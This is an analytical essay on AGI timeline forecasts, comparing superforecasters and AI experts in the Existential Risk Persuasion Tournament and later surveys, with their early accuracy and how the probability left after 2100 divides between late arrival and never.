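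People who think AGI requires a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet will expect it later, without necessarily doubting that it will come. The breakthrough could take ten years or eighty, so they spread their probability over a longer period. That fits the superforecasters' answers reasonably well, though many AI researchers held the same view.

### Who the experts were

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, repeats the tournament's statement that its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. One participant, Peter McCluskey, complained afterward about not noticing anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Both accounts can be true, because participants mostly saw their own teams.

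Only five AI specialists answered the Bostrom question, so the result could depend heavily on which specialists took part. On the stricter question asked after the tournament, 23 specialists answered, and their forecast was just seven points above the superforecasters'. The specialists' forecast of 46% by 2050 on the Bostrom question may therefore not reflect the view of AI researchers in general.

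People who choose to study catastrophes may also differ from superforecasters in ways unrelated to AI. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to human extinction from every cause, including nuclear and biological weapons. The difference was much larger for AI, where the median AI expert gave extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A general readiness to expect dramatic events may therefore explain part of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain why the difference was so much larger for AI.

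### Catastrophe and impossibility

Experts' greater fear of catastrophe doesn't explain why they left less probability after 2100 than superforecasters did. Experts gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%, and that difference alone should have led experts to leave more. Even if AI caused the extinction in half of the experts' scenarios, so that AGI probably came first, the other half would still have given experts more reason than superforecasters to expect that people would never build AGI.

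A better explanation may be that the groups disagreed about whether AGI is possible. In a discussion of extinction risk from AI, Team 337 reported that the less worried members doubt that AI will develop quickly "and indeed question if it will reach the AGI stage at all". These members were clearly considering that AGI might never arrive, but they gave no probability for it. A large disagreement between the groups on this point would also have made the gap between their forecasts wider for 2100 than for 2050, unless an even larger disagreement about timing hid the effect.

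Most of the other obstacles in the rationales were temporary. Team 341 expected hostile governments, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners to attack AGI systems, which would slow "and perhaps at times" reverse their development. A ten-year setback could delay AGI from 2095 to 2105.

### Four months of debate

The tournament paid people to persuade each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither superforecasters nor experts materially changed the other group's views. Hadshar gives the change in the standard deviation of answers over the tournament.

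| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | down 42% | up 207% |
| Date of advanced AI | down 38% | up 35% |

The superforecasters moved closer to one another, as usually happens when people can read each other's reasons and numbers. The 207% is weak evidence of broad disagreement among the experts, because one person can change a small group's spread that much. If five experts begin at 40%, 44%, 46%, 48% and 52%, and the one at 40% drops to 18%, the spread triples even though the other four haven't changed their minds and the median is still 46%.

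The debate brought the superforecasters' forecasts closer together, but they still disagreed with the experts. Critics had plausible explanations: the participants had dozens of other questions to answer, some teams became less active, and perhaps nobody had argued the case for danger from AI well enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again the following spring with fewer people and more time.

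### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, came from the tournament. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the eleven "concerned" participants. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and in moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's positions.

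By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well, but they still disagreed, so misunderstanding was evidently not the main problem. The sceptics' median forecast for catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several people attributed their change to the public reaction to GPT-4 rather than to anything they had heard in the project.

The arrival of "powerful AI", meaning AI that beats people at nearly all cognitive work, was not the source of the disagreement either. Assuming that nothing else wiped out humanity first, the sceptics gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive by 2100, and the concerned group gave 12%.

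The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 20.4% chance that developers would build powerful AI by 2100 but that it wouldn't be widely used, for example because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance. If a question counted only widely used AI as AGI, adding these figures to the earlier ones would bring the remainder to about 30% for the sceptics and 16% for the concerned group. A change of definition could turn near-agreement into a gap larger than the tournament's gap for 2100.

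Both groups also forecast the year, if ever, in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "Never", which Rosenberg and colleagues suppose meant a less than 50% chance of it ever happening. In interviews and written comments, sceptics attributed the long delay to slow progress in robotics and to a last few tasks that would still need people, as with self-driving cars. Someone can evidently consider powerful AI close to certain this century and still expect AI dominance to take four centuries or never happen.

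At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about harm from AI over the next thousand years. The harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and very low human well-being.

| When the harm occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

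These are medians of separate answers, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The sceptics' forecasts for harm by 2100 leave a remainder of 92.4%. Between 22 and 32 percentage points of that were for harm in later centuries, depending on which medians one uses. If the survey had stopped at 2100, most readers would have taken the whole remainder to mean that AI was safe. The concerned group put almost all of its remainder on no harm at all. The AGI forecasts lack this kind of breakdown, which took one extra survey to get. That survey didn't ask about the arrival of powerful AI after 2100.

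The two sides may have disagreed about catastrophe because they started from different assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. One commenter there objected that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, whatever their temperament, because they have no precedents to cite. That seems right, and it applies to predictions of AGI by 2050 as much as to predictions of extinction.

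The follow-up is limited evidence about the tournament because the organisers chose people for their views on risk rather than timing, and GPT-4 had just come out. But the results make it much harder to believe that superforecasters in general had left probability after 2100 because they thought powerful AI was impossible.

### The superforecasters' case as it stood in 2022

The superforecasters had good reasons for doubt when they submitted their final answers in October 2022. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and researchers had been predicting for decades that human-level AI was near. Driverless cars were a recent example of such a promise failing. Team 343 wrote that the first 90% of the driverless-car problem had taken about 10% of the work.

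Money also looked like a hard limit. Team 341 extrapolated the growth in spending on the largest AI projects and found that spending would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's entire budget. A forecaster who saw that this growth couldn't continue, and who doubted that better algorithms would compensate, had good reason to expect AGI a decade or two later.

The people giving early dates were also a self-selected group. Those who expect AGI soon are more likely to study it, write about it and forecast it on Metaculus, so a superforecaster who deferred to them would have been deferring to enthusiasts. Team 341 suspected that Metaculus users underestimated how hard it would be for one system to do everything at once. Superforecasters had also earned their title partly by predicting that dramatic events wouldn't happen, which is correct for most questions that last a year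 or two.

The superforecasters gave AGI about a one in five chance of arriving by 2050 and three in four by 2100, which doesn't fit well with the criticism that they couldn't imagine rapid change. Their weakest forecast, even at the time, was 1% by 2030. Doubts about budgets and breakthroughs justified a low probability for the next eight years, but to go as low as 1%, they had to be quite confident that those doubts were correct.

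### Early results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. Three of these are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
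|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on all four questions, but still not good. The experts had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2030, while the superforecasters had expected it in 2035. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But they all depend on the general pace of AI, so a forecaster who misjudged that pace would miss on all four. Counted as one result of average strength, they favour the experts by a little under 3 to 1.

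Outside AI, the superforecasters' caution made their forecasts more accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. It is sensible to expect specialists to be too optimistic about their own field, though this happened to be wrong for AI.

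The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. The individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend, so the results gave some support to both sides of the argument over history and trends.

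The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the risk of nuclear war and other disasters by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy didn't show whose long-run views to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. The published summary gives no such comparison for the date of AGI. A forecaster who expected the Olympiad result ten years too late may well have expected AGI too late as well.

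Later forecasts went wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July.

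Todd's scoring is less systematic than the institute's, because Todd chose which forecasts to include and had made some of them as a member of LEAP's panel. But that selection can hardly explain errors this large. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The experts' error on this question was larger than the superforecasters' error on the Olympiad.

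Todd's account of one personal mistake may explain many of the others. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. A careful forecaster ought to split the difference in that position, though doing so will look foolish whenever a trend holds. The cautious view held up on the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one.

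### The near-agreement of 2026

By spring 2026 the gap seemed to have closed. Both groups on LEAP's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier than the experts'. The natural explanation is that the superforecasters had been more wrong and so had more to correct.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the experts' remaining probability rose from 15% to 20% during four years in which AI beat their forecasts. The same people answering the same question would be unlikely to become more doubtful about AGI this century after that. Something else must have raised the figure, possibly LEAP's different mix of experts, which includes many economists and policy specialists, or its demanding definition of AGI. The question was also about a majority vote of the panel, which gives everyone a reason to move toward what they think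 their colleagues believe.

Any of these could have narrowed the gap without anyone in the tournament changing their mind. Todd found that superforecasters still expected slower progress than experts did on recent capability questions, which suggests that they hadn't simply adopted the experts' outlook. Someone would have to ask the tournament's participants question 51 again to find out whether they had changed their minds.

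### What the early misses change about the years after 2100

The misses are good evidence that the superforecasters' numbers for 2030 and 2050 were too low. They also suggest that the experts' numbers were too low, so moving the superforecasters' numbers halfway toward the experts' would probably not be enough. Faster progress before 2050 also lowers the remaining probability, because fewer futures reach 2100 without AGI.

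How it changes the division of the remainder depends on why a forecaster thought AGI might never come. Take an invented superforecaster who in 2022 gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2100, 15% to late arrival and 10% to "never". Her late arrivals are all futures in which progress is slow, and she considers the results of the next few years three times less likely in those futures than in the ones where AGI comes by 2100. If her "never" is about a war or a permanent ban, those results are no less likely there, because a war in 2060 doesn't slow progress in 2025. If it is about a technical barrier, she might think them three times less likely there too. Bayes' rule then gives:

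| | In 2022 | Later, if "never" means war or a ban | Later, if "never" means a technical barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2100 | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| Late arrival | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| Never | 10% | 11% | 4% |

In the middle column, her remainder falls from 25% to 17%, but the share of it that is "never" rises from two fifths to two thirds. Slow progress has become a less believable reason for reaching 2100 without AGI, so permanent obstacles account for more of the remainder. Her 11% for "never" is a little too high, since an earlier AGI leaves less time for a war to prevent it. In the last column, late arrival and "never" shrink in the same proportion, so the original split between them is unchanged.

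The factor of three for a technical barrier is the most doubtful number here. A barrier that stopped machines from doing well at mathematics would have appeared by now, but one that affected only the last few human abilities left for machines to match might not show up in any test so far. A forecaster who believed in that second kind of barrier in 2022 could reasonably still believe in it now.
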